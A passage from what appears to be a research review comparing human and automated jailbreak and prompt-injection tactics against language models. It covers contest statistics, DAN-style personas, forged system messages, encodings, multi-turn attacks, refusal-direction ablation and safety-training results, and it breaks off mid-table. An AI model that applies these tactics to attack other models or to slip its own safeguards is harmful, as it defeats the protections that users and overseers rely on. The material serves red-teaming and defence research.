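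The penalty is smaller for a rare language, because once a text has begun in Yoruba, the next words become more predictable. But the attacker's starting model rarely writes in Yoruba and may do so badly. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) finds that plain translation no longer works well, but that attacks spread over several turns do. Replacing machine translation with human translators raised the success of those attacks by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu. The targets had looked safer in these languages mainly because the attacks were badly written.

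An attacker model's own safety training sometimes interferes with the attack. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to translate harmful requests into a classical language, but for a substantial minority of them the model produced a refusal instead of a translation. The target then received that refusal rather than an attack, so the measured success rate understates how vulnerable the target is.

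An encoded attack can also fail because the target model can't decode it. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the open models tested could decode ROT13, and Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either. An attack that fails for this reason isn't evidence about the model's safety training, and a more capable successor may lose this accidental protection. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models and measured how much worse the jailbroken models did on ordinary benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

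To learn whether a target resists encoded requests, a tester has to send them directly and check both that the encoded text still contains the request and that the target can decode harmless text encoded the same way. *Blind, Not Weak* reports the first of these checks for Base64, and all 120 of its encoded requests decoded exactly.

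## How machine tactics compare with those of human jailbreakers

People were jailbreaking chatbots before anyone automated the work, and they used many of the tactics that automated attackers use now. Most automated attackers run on language models that were probably trained on text about human jailbreaks, so this overlap is weaker evidence of real weaknesses in the target models than if people and machines had found the tactics separately. The comparison is also limited because people and machines rarely attack under the same conditions.

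### Which tactics appear

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They sorted the prompts into 131 groups by similarity of wording and studied the 11 largest. In the most widely shared group, users told ChatGPT to become DAN, short for "do anything now", a character that doesn't have to follow the rules. In other groups, users claimed to switch on a developer mode, declared the conversation exempt from the usual ethics, or set the request in a fictional world.

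Like human jailbreakers, automated attackers rely heavily on roles, false premises and fiction, but often in a different form. The DAN persona openly rejects the rules, whereas Burzyński and colleagues' attackers often used tutors and scientists. This difference may have more to do with the targets' age and defenses than with who is attacking. One of those automated attackers also dropped its openly adversarial scenes as the target's refusals came back. Among human jailbreakers, the DAN group of prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, which Shen and colleagues tentatively attribute to OpenAI's fixes.

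Other tactics are found mainly by machines or mainly by people. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that searches with access to a model's internals can find unnatural-looking but very effective inputs that people often miss. People, however, can take ideas from anywhere. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a strategy that human red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) based partly on an episode of the cartoon *Rick and Morty* in which a character breaks a simulator by overloading it with detail. A language model may be able to describe the same episode, but training that rewards only success gives it no incentive to look for such an idea once a familiar tactic works.

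### How often each tactic appears

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in material that AI agents would read. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. About 272,000 attempts against 13 models produced 8,648 successes, or 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced many of the 13, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the contest up to August 2026.

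The researchers used language models to list tactics, then checked the list by hand and cut it to 27. They assigned about four tactics to each attempt. The table shows nine of the 27 tactics, with shares calculated from the published counts.

| Tactic | Share of attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a valid reason | 51% | 3.5% |
| Impersonating the user or an authority | 41% | 3.4% |
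| Faking a system message | 30% | 3.6% |
| Inventing earlier messages | 21% | 3.7% |
| Encoding or hiding text | 9% | 3.4% |
| Faking the model's own reasoning | 5% | 4.3% |
| Giving the model a new persona | 5% | 3.3% |
| Simulation, game or fiction | 3% | 3.7% |
| Switching language | 0.6% | 1.9% |

How often people used a tactic had little to do with how well it worked. They claimed to have a valid reason 15 times as often as they used fiction, yet fiction succeeded slightly more often. Of the 27 tactics, 24 had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%. These rates are hard to tell apart partly because most attempts combined several tactics, so each tactic's rate also reflects the others used with it.

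The counts also mostly reflect a fairly small group, since the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The contest's requirement of concealment influenced the counts too. In about 44% of attempts, participants told the agent to act without informing the user.

PIMiner's automated prompt injections, like human ones, relied on forgery far more than on roles or fiction. The two sets of labels don't match exactly, but the similarity suggests that the task rather than the attacker makes roles and fiction rarer in prompt injection than in jailbreaks.

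A rare tactic can still be very useful. The most reusable attack in the contest combined fiction with forged authority. Its planted text described a simulated world and supplied a fake control panel for it. One participant wrote all 63 nearly identical versions, which together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The participant reused the attack much as an automated attacker reuses a template that earns reward.

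Frequency means something different again for jailbreaks shared online, where the popularity of a prompt such as DAN partly reflects copying. About 79% of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak did so only once. Groups with at least nine prompts appeared on an average of seven sites or channels, while smaller groups appeared on two. Shen and colleagues think people spread and varied the prompts that worked and let the others disappear. This resembles evolutionary search and can narrow the range of tactics in the same way.

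### How far they adapt

Some early jailbreakers kept adapting their prompts for months. One Discord account refined and shared 36 of them over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than 10% of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update seems to have blocked particular wordings better than the tactics behind them.

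People also adapt within a conversation. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Their 537 successful conversations contained 2,912 prompts, about five each. On requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful behaviours, 92% of the successes took more than one turn. One tactic that worked against all four defences depended on hiding the real aim and approaching it gradually. In another contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), an attacker used several turns to get an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records.

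Automated attackers can also spread an attack over several turns. Of those that Kritz and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was most successful with six turns and Gemini 1.5 Pro with three. In longer conversations, they drifted off topic and lost track of the harmful request. Both models date from 2024, so newer attackers can probably manage more turns.

The same attackers learned more between conversations. Each could review its failed attempts before trying again, and none found a useful attack on the first try. In these reviews, the models often kept their basic approach but changed how they justified or phrased the request. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that automated approaches had higher success rates than manual ones on most of its challenges, especially those that called for systematic exploration, though manual work sometimes did better on those that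 needed creative reasoning. If the more skilled participants were also more likely to automate, skill would explain part of the gap.

### Machines that use human strategies

Kritz and colleagues combined human and machine attackers. They persuaded safety-trained models to help test other models and gave these attackers general advice on jailbreaking. For each of 200 HarmBench requests, an attacker planned an approach, held a conversation with the target and reviewed the outcome with help from a judge. It first had up to ten attempts with strategies it chose itself. If those failed, it worked through eight strategies written by human red-teamers, with up to ten attempts at each. The human strategies included fiction, a villain character and a required output format.

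With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the attacker, the method succeeded on 97.5% of requests to GPT-4o, matching the success rate of human red-teamers. Scale AI's *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak*, a summary of an earlier version, gives 93% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the attacker and 98% for people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a harder target than GPT-4o, and the best attacker, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on only 60.5% of requests to it.

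The human strategies raised success more against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than against GPT-4o, which may mean that the machines needed human ideas to get past a stronger defence. The extra attempts could also explain the gain, because the machines received the eight human strategies only after their own had failed, and this gave them up to 80 more attempts. Persistence alone is a less likely explanation, since the researchers found diminishing returns beyond ten attempts with one strategy. A proper control would give the attacker 80 more attempts with strategies of its own.

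### How well they work, and under what conditions

Human and machine success rates are hard to compare unless the targets and rules are the same. GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of Shen and colleagues' forbidden questions without any jailbreak, because the list included subjects such as political lobbying and legal advice. The 55 human prompts raised this to 68.5% on average, and the best reached 99.8%. In the prompt injection contest, people succeeded on about 3% of attempts, but they faced newer models and a very different task.

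*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compares human and machine attacks more directly. It reports on a contest with over 500 participants and an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier prompts. The contest and the search had 29 scenarios in common. The table shows this comparison alongside the two that used HarmBench.

| Comparison | Human effort | Machine effort | Result |
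|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Han and colleagues | Up to three experts per request, 30 minutes each | Six methods, one turn each | People ahead by 19.6 to 65.4 points on three defences |
| Kritz and colleagues | Up to three experts per request, 30 minutes each | Up to 90 conversations per request | About equal against GPT-4o |
| Nasr and colleagues | All participants pooled | One search per scenario, up to 800 queries | People 100%, machine 69% |

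Li, Han and colleagues compared people who could hold a conversation with automated attacks that could not, so their result may owe more to the extra turns than to human skill. The six automated methods they tested are also old, and two had access to the target's internals, which the people lacked. The study is still useful to anyone who relies on automated tests, because the human red-teamers had more success against a commercial defence called Cygnet than against another defence, RR, although automated attacks had made Cygnet look safer. The automated figures for Cygnet came from its developers' own tests, so the two rankings are only roughly comparable.

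The contest's pooled score also favors people. If 100 participants each had an independent 5% chance of solving a scenario, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them solved 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two people. The search might have done better with several independent runs, since its results varied a lot.

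The human participants also had less information than the automated search. They didn't know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was in place. When the defence was a filter, the search could use the filter's confidence score to improve the next prompt.

Kritz and colleagues also used different judges for the two kinds of jailbreak. Human reviewers checked the human ones, while a language model made the final decision on the machine ones. The researchers advise against ranking their attackers against people and recommend comparing one model attacker with another. OpenAI's GPT-Red later had a higher success rate than human red-teamers, though Wallace and colleagues also qualify that comparison.

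Prizes can change which tactics people choose. Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge and deducted points for every token. These rules discourage long, elaborate stories. By contrast, the jailbreaks people shared online averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. A machine trained under the same scoring rule would probably stop using long stories too.

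The people who enter red teaming contests have also changed. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer in the company's original contests was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking models. Attacking agents now takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive says that fewer people are able and willing to do it, even with $300,000 in prizes. If contests increasingly attract technical specialists, the tactics recorded as human will probably include more forged system messages and fewer characters like DAN.

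### How much the machines inherited

Human tactics can reach an automated attacker in several ways. The attacker model's pretraining data may include jailbreaks, and its instructions may contain more. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* describes a common set-up in which the attacker's prompt includes examples chosen by people. Developers also build what they learn from human jailbreakers into their tools. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study of 92 people writing jailbreaks and an automatic generator based on the findings.

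Without specific human guidance about tactics, the search run by Nasr and colleagues tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and forged system logs. At a glance, the researchers saw no strategy that was completely new to the literature or the internet. This fits the idea that the search inherited its tactics from humans, but it was a quick impression, and nobody applied the same test to the human participants, most of whose attacks may not have been new either.

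*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested whether an automated attacker needs human tactics in its library. The system succeeded 75% of the time with only human-developed attacks and 78% with only attacks that an AI agent had proposed, so it did not need to start with human attacks. However, the agent's underlying model had probably read about such attacks, so its proposals may not have been independent of them.

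Kritz and colleagues thought that some of their models' jailbreaks were unlike anything people or earlier algorithms would write. Their example from o3 combined several justifications, a historical setting and many euphemisms in one message that sounded like the work of a professional. Each element was familiar, so only the combination was new. Human advice may have influenced even the combination, because the attackers had received human-written instructions to use euphemisms and give many reasons for complying. They also received this advice before the attempts in which they chose their own strategies, so those attempts don't show what a model would invent without help.

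A tactic that an automated attacker learned from humans can still reveal a real weakness. Suppose a model learned about fictional framing from a 2023 forum post and then trained against a 2026 target. Reinforcement learning would make the tactic rarer if the target resisted it, so if the tactic became more common, it must have earned reward against that target. Learning from humans is a bigger problem for conclusions about tactics the attacker doesn't use, because an attacker that starts with human tactics may never try one that people overlooked. To measure the influence of human tactics, researchers would have to vary the attacker's training data while keeping the target and the reward the same.

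## Whether a recurring tactic reveals the target or the attacker

When several automated attackers all come to rely on fictional framing, fiction may be exposing a common flaw in safety training. The attackers could also agree because they learned from the same human jailbreaks, or because their judges all gave high scores to the sort of answer that fiction tends to produce. A developer needs to fix a flaw in the target, but an overlap between attackers or judges mostly means that the tests are missing other tactics.

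### What each explanation predicts

If a tactic recurs because targets share a weakness, how often attackers use it should depend on the target. Attackers built on different models should converge on the tactic against a vulnerable target and abandon it against a resistant one. Training against a vulnerable target should also make the tactic more common, even if the attacker seldom used it at the start.

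If a tactic recurs because attackers share habits, its frequency should depend on the attacker. An attacker that wrote a lot of role-play before it was trained to attack should still write a lot afterwards, whichever model it attacks. Attackers with different training data should use different tactics against the same target, and all of them may miss a tactic that works but was rare in their data.

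If a tactic recurs because judges share preferences, changing the judge should change the tactics found, even with the same attacker and target. A judge that gives high scores to long technical answers favours expert roles, and one that checks only for refusal phrases favours translation. If this explanation is right, human reviewers would also reject many of the successes that made the tactic common.

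More than one of these explanations can be true. A tactic's final share can depend on both its starting share and its reward, and the reward depends on both the target and the judge.

### A crossed experiment

Researchers could separate the explanations by training every attacker against every target under every judge, then counting the tactics in each combination. The invented results below show the share of attacks that use role-play, for two attackers (A and B), two targets (X and Y) and two judges (1 and 2).

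| Attacker | Target | Judge | Share follows the target | Share follows the attacker | Share follows the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| A | X | 2 | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| A | Y | 1 | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| A | Y | 2 | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| B | X | 1 | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| B | X | 2 | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| B | Y | 1 | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| B | Y | 2 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A study that ran only the combination in the top row would find 70% role-play whichever explanation was right. With all eight combinations, the effect of the target is the average share against X minus the average share against Y, which is 50 percentage points in the "follows the target" column and zero in the other two. The effects of the attacker and the judge are calculated the same way. Real results would probably be a mixture of these patterns, and some effects might appear only in certain combinations,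 for example if role-play worked on X only when A wrote it.

The experiment could also produce about 70% in every row. This would happen if both targets were equally weak to role-play, both attackers had the same habit, or both judges had the same preference. Crossing available models may therefore not distinguish these explanations, because the models may be too similar. The researchers would have to create differences on purpose. They could use two copies of one target, with only one hardened against role-play, and two copies of one attacker, with only one trained on text that includes jailbreaks.

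Each combination would also need several runs. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained the same attacker three times against the same starting target with the same judge. Each run had its own random seed and set of 96 training requests. By the end, hypothetical framing, a category that includes fiction, made up 79%, 63% and 32% of successful attacks in the three runs. In the third, an invented backstory was almost as common, at 30%.

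The standard deviation of those three shares is about 24 points, so with one run per combination, chance would often produce a gap of 30 points between two rows of the table. With three runs per combination, or 24 in all, each effect compares 12 runs with 12 others and has a standard error of about 10 points. That would be enough to detect an effect of 50 points but not one of 10. Because the standard deviation is estimated from only three runs, these figures are a rough guide to the size of experiment required.

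The attackers' instructions should not name any tactics, and researchers should record what each attacker writes before training. They should also count the tactics in failed attacks, because an attack's success already depends on the target and the judge.

### Which combinations researchers have tested

Published studies cover parts of this design. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models attack nine targets in ten-turn conversations. Padmakumar and colleagues varied the target and the judge while training one attacker. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* covers the most attacker-target pairs, using attackers fine-tuned to remove their refusals. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared a target that keeps training with one that stays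 frozen.

| Study | Attackers | Targets | Judges used during the attack | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tava, three seeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tactics in each run |
| Tava, frozen and updated target | 1 | 1, in two conditions | 1 | Tactics and variety |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 2 options | Success and variety |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | 4 | 9 | None | Tactics, pooled over all pairs |
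| *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* | 22 | 29 | Usually the attacker itself | Success |

The studies with many attackers and targets don't report tactics for each attacker-target pair, and the studies that track tactics closely each use one attacker and one target.

The study by Hagendorff and colleagues comes closest to providing the missing evidence. Their attackers used flattery or rapport in 84.8% of messages, an educational or research context in 68.6%, a hypothetical situation in 65.7% and dense technical jargon in 44.4%. These strategies largely matched the ones suggested in the instructions, which were the same for all four attackers. The attackers received no training, and the three judges scored the conversations only afterwards, so a judge's preferences could not have influenced the tactics. The shared instructions are the simplest explanation for why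 the attackers used similar tactics.

Success rates in the same experiment varied widely by attacker and target. The best attacker, DeepSeek-R1, got a maximally harmful answer from at least one target on 90% of the 70 requests, while Qwen3 235B did so on 12.9%. The figures by target ranged from 2.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. After a success, DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped asking, while Grok 3 Mini pressed for more detail. Breaking down the existing tactic counts by attacker and target would show whether the tactics varied as much as the success rates, without requiring new conversations.

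Padmakumar and colleagues' attacker tended to use the disguises suggested in its instructions, so counting its tactics wouldn't reveal its own preferences. The judge was either Qwen3 8B or the target model itself. Using the target as judge generally trained a better attacker, but then changing the target also changed the judge.

Some of what the attacker learned may have been specific to the training goals and judges. Its success rate more than doubled on the training goals, where a language model judged the answers, but rose only from 20.9% to 29.4% on held-out goals, where rule-based detectors judged them. Because the goals and the judge both changed, the smaller gain can't be attributed to the judge alone.

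*Capability-Based Scaling Trends* provides the best direct test of the judge's influence. The researchers ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and different judges. More capable judges were better at picking out the most promising prompt, but the share of requests on which at least one of 25 prompts succeeded hardly changed. They concluded that the judge affects which prompt is selected, not how good the prompts are. However, PAIR's judge only gives feedback within a session. In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores change the attacker's weights, so its preferences can influence the tactics far more.

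Two results from earlier sections suggest that the target influences which tactics attackers find. The strategies in PIMiner's library were unevenly spread across its four targets, and the most common successful tactic in CoFiBreak's conversations differed between GPT-5-mini and Claude. The expert roles that Burzyński and colleagues' attackers reached from different seeds are weaker evidence of the target's influence, because every attacker began as the same Qwen model.

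### When training overrides the attacker's habits

Tava's attacker, Qwen2.5 14B, received no descriptions or examples of tactics. In the first three rounds of training, hypothetical framing made up 7% to 8% of everything it wrote. In the last three rounds, that share was 74%, 62% and 41% in the three runs. A tendency the attacker had before training would not produce such a large rise, so training must have rewarded this tactic. Even in the early rounds, hypothetical framing was more common among successful attacks than among attacks in general.

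That leaves the target and the judge. Tava's second paper compared each new attack with the most similar attack from the previous round on the same request. Over the first twelve rounds, the new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier one had succeeded. This advantage was the same whether the target kept training or stayed frozen, and updating the target didn't noticeably shrink it. Something about these attacks kept working, but the reason could have been either a weakness in the original target or a preference of the judge.

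The updates may also have been too small to matter. Each one took about 12 training steps, and the attacker's success rate mostly kept rising. Attacks narrowed sooner against the frozen target. After 12 rounds, they had kept 50% of their original variety against the frozen target and 89% against the updated one, but by round 24 the figures were 52% and 55%. The early gap could partly be chance, because each condition had only one run and the two runs had already diverged before the target was first updated.

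Tava proposes two tests that don't require retraining. Scoring the same attacks with a second judge and a human check would show whether the advantage comes from the first judge. Sending the attacks to another target would show whether the advantage comes from the first target. Neither test can show which tactics the attacker would have found if it had trained under different conditions.

The labels are another weakness. Each successful attack got only one label, based on which of seven short descriptions was closest to its embedding. If an attack placed an expert persona inside a hypothetical scenario, either the persona or the scenario could determine the label. Role-play made up only 2% of late successes and claims of authority almost none, but those totals may leave out roles and claims that accompanied other tactics.

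An attacker can't be rewarded for a tactic it never tries. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* lists past-tense questions, requests split into pieces and attacks over several turns as tactics that people discovered and automated methods don't produce naturally. Once discovered, these tactics work well across many models. The targets are vulnerable to them, so their absence from automated attacks must come from the attackers or the training set-up.

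Human attackers have habits too. In a red-teaming challenge described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), participants used impersonation or fiction most often, in 51% of adversarial conversations, but a family of tactics called data poisoning had the highest success rate, at 17.2%. Encoding and obfuscation had the lowest, at 9.4%.

RAILS starts its search from random noise, so its results give some idea of what an attacker finds without a language model's writing habits. The most common of its six strategies were manipulating the format and manipulating the instructions or context. Role-play appeared but did not dominate, so language-model attackers may favour it partly because they write fluent stories. But RAILS also had a different objective, which could equally explain the difference.

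### Li and colleagues' transfer test

A tactic that works on models the attacker never trained against is more likely to exploit a weakness those models share with the target. Li and colleagues trained their first-round attacker against Llama 3.1 8B, then tried its prompts on other models, using the best of 25 prompts for each goal. The last column shows the results when they replaced the real conversations in the first stage of the attacker's training with synthetic ones.

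| Target | Exact harmful sentences | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, synthetic chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, system setting | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, user setting | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The attacks transferred almost perfectly to a larger Llama model but much less well to the two closed models, both from 2024. Models from one developer may share weaknesses because they share training data and methods. The attacker also started from Llama 3.1 8B, so it had the same pretraining as its target. Testing an attacker from another family would show whether the shared pretraining affected transfer. Transfer can also vary within a family. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks succeed up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models.

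Li and colleagues ran the comparison with synthetic chats because the real ones, from WildChat, might contain jailbreaks. WildChat is one of the two collections from which WildTeaming mined human tactics. The synthetic chats came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations written by language models.

Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker succeeded on all 50 requests with either starting collection, so it evidently didn't need the human jailbreaks in WildChat. But because neither version ever failed, the test can't show whether one version found tactics more easily or had more of them.

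The synthetic version did much worse on the closed models. Successful requests fell from 14 to none in one GPT-4o setting and from 13 to none on Claude, drops too large to be chance. The drops from eight to four in the other GPT-4o setting and from 49 to 44 on the larger Llama model could easily be chance.

Human tactics may transfer better because people developed them against ChatGPT and other widely used models, and the attacker may have learned them from WildChat. If so, the result supports both the habits explanation and the shared-weakness explanation. The attacker would have learned the tactics from its training data, but the tactics would have worked only because the closed models were vulnerable to them.

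The two collections also differ in other ways. The synthetic one had 1,049,476 examples, all with prompts of fewer than 100 tokens. The real one had 110,163, with prompts of 128 to 1,024 characters, so many of them probably exceeded 100 tokens. An attacker that learned to write short, uniform prompts might transfer badly even if neither collection contained any jailbreaks. Li and colleagues also compared success rates, not tactics, so we don't know whether the synthetic version used fewer personas or fewer claimed purposes.

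The synthetic chats also didn't remove every human influence. Llama 3.1 8B had probably read about jailbreaks during pretraining, and so had the models that wrote UltraChat. A better test would be to replace only the jailbreaks in WildChat with ordinary prompts of similar length, then count the tactics each attacker ended up with. If personas became rarer and transfer got worse, the human examples would be the likely cause.

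### From one refusal direction to several

Research on models' activations can help show whether different tactics exploit the same weakness. The single refusal direction mentioned earlier comes from work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024. To find such a direction, researchers average the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtract the average on prompts that it answers. They can then remove the direction from any activation *h* with

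*h* ← *h* − ⟨*h*, *r*⟩ *r*

where *r* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1 and ⟨*h*, *r*⟩ measures how strongly *h* points along it. In chat models that answered without reasoning first, removing the direction reliably stopped refusals and did little damage to general ability.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts make a model's activations less similar to the refusal direction. Role-play, false purposes and rewording could all be ways to turn refusal off if it worked like a single switch. Their recurrence would then be good evidence of one weakness in the targets, and strengthening the switch might protect against all of them.

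Later findings were more complicated. Chowdhury and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, in which Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent refusal directions and Yeo and colleagues found individual features that causally affect refusal. Other work, discussed earlier, separated recognizing harm from deciding to refuse.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the single-direction account of refusal on four open reasoning models. They calculated the direction from the end of the prompt and, separately, from the whole chain of thought. Removing it made all four models comply with more harmful requests, but less reliably than in models without reasoning. It also typically lowered scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models seems to be harder to separate from other abilities, although the method may have found a poor approximation of the direction. Reasoning models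 are now common, so the single-direction account is doubtful as a description of current targets.

### Whether different tactics take the same route

A weak refusal signal after a successful jailbreak is little evidence of how the attack worked, because almost any attack that stops the model from refusing would end with that signal weakened. Researchers have to look at what happened earlier to tell such attacks apart.

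*HARC* compares three attacks in this way: the DAN persona, PAIR, and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task. The table shows how the model's harm and refusal signals behaved while it read the prompt and then while it answered.

| Attack | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Intact | Suppressed | Recover strongly |
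| PAIR | Pushed below zero | Active | Recover strongly |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

The DAN pattern roughly fits competing objectives, since the model detects the harm but doesn't act on it. CodeAttack looks more like mismatched generalization. The model's activations on CodeAttack prompts were close to those on harmless ones, perhaps because the disguise kept the model from recognizing the request. Training a model to act on its harm signal might therefore help against DAN but do little against CodeAttack until the model has started answering.

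PAIR is the hardest to fit into either account. The refusal signal was active and the model still complied, which a single switch can't easily explain. But PAIR is a search method, not a tactic. Its prompts can use a persona, a claimed purpose or a rewording, so an average over all of them may not describe any one well.

*NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a visual tool for examining jailbreaks inside models, also suggests that attacks take separate routes. An expert using the tool found that some families of attack shared a pathway, while rewritten instructions took a different, less conspicuous one. This was one person's reading of a few patterns, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) describes another mechanism for the gibberish strings that GCG produces, in which the string draws the model's attention and suppresses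 its representation of the instruction.

If there are several routes, the recurrence of role-play and that of rewording need separate explanations. Evidence from activations can show that a tactic exploits something real in a target, but not why an attacker used it rather than another that also works. Researchers could combine this evidence with the crossed experiment by measuring how strongly role-play suppresses refusal in each target before any attacker trains against it. If a shared weakness explains the recurrence, attackers should use role-play most against the targets where it suppresses refusal most. If they use it equally often against all targets, biases in the attackers or the judge are more likely to be responsible.

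## What happens when models are trained on the discovered tactics

If role-play and rewording exploit the same weakness, training a model to resist one should also help it resist the other. Training against one tactic and then trying the other is a stronger test than measuring activations, because it shows which attacks stop working once a weakness is repaired.

How much a result means depends on whether the researchers held out only prompts, or also tactics, subjects or entire attackers.

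### New prompts with familiar tactics

The easiest test to pass uses new requests disguised in a way the model has already seen. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, since rewording the same harmful request changes the model's answer. It therefore trains the model to refuse a disguised request just as it refuses the plain one. The training data paired 100 HarmBench requests with jailbreaks from PAIR, and the test used another 100 requests in the same format. Even a perfect score would be little evidence about tactics that PAIR seldom uses. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applies a harder test to the same idea, using jailbreaks from other collections and harmless prompts that look harmful.

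The training results in *WildTeaming at Scale* show how much this choice of test matters. The researchers used tactics mined from real conversations to build WildJailbreak, a collection of about 262,000 prompts with model answers. The prompts are plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests, harmful requests disguised with two to seven tactics, and harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. The researchers then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions plus different parts of the collection. The first three columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the share of harmless lookalikes that the model refused.

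| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | New WildJailbreak attacks | Jailbreaks people shared online | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful requests only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Disguised requests, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
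| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Llama 2 is long out of date, but the comparison between rows is still useful. The model trained only on disguised harmful requests complied with 1.0% of new attacks from the same source as its training data, but jailbreaks written by people still worked 44.3% of the time. The tactics in those jailbreaks were mostly not new, since WildTeaming had mined its own from human jailbreaks, so unfamiliar wording from an unfamiliar source was enough to get past the training.

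The same model refused nearly every harmful request disguised with jailbreak tactics but answered almost a third of the plain ones. It also refused more than half of the harmless prompts that used those tactics. Much of what it had learned, then, was to refuse the tactics whether or not the request was harmful. XSTest, a standard check for over-refusal that includes plain harmless questions with alarming words, would have missed this. The model refused 7.2% on that test, slightly less than the model trained without safety data.

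Adding harmless lookalikes fixed most of this and also cut the success rate of the human jailbreaks from 44.3% to 16.0%. Some of the gain may come from quantity, because the combined set probably had twice as many disguised prompts. But the harmless examples should also help in themselves. If every persona in the training data comes with a harmful request, a model can get every answer right by refusing all personas. That rule fails half the time when half the personas come with harmless requests, so the model has to learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

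Training on human jailbreaks transferred poorly to WildJailbreak's attacks. A mixture of older public safety data, which included the DAN collection of jailbreaks shared online, reduced the success of DAN-style jailbreaks from 66.0% to 27.3%, but that of WildJailbreak's attacks only from 71.0% to 67.7%. The researchers suspect that the older data had poor model answers, because much of it was designed for comparing pairs of answers rather than for imitation. The weak transfer may therefore reflect the quality of the data as well as the choice of tactics.

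### New tactics, and why a stronger attacker may not help

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *PIPETTE* whether an attacker that succeeds more often also provides better training data. They used two existing prompt injection attackers trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith. They ran each one for 250 steps on 560 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, and saved every injection that worked. They then trained the target model on the saved injections, either by reinforcement learning or by supervised fine-tuning.

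The test used 40 combinations from another benchmark and three attack methods not used in training. One was a fixed set of injections that forge chat formatting, and the other two were search programs that could revise an injection up to about 250 times per task. The table gives the success rate of whichever of the three worked best. It also includes a new attacker built by He and colleagues.

| Source of the training attacks | Qwen3 4B: training tasks broken | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B: training tasks broken | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
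|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
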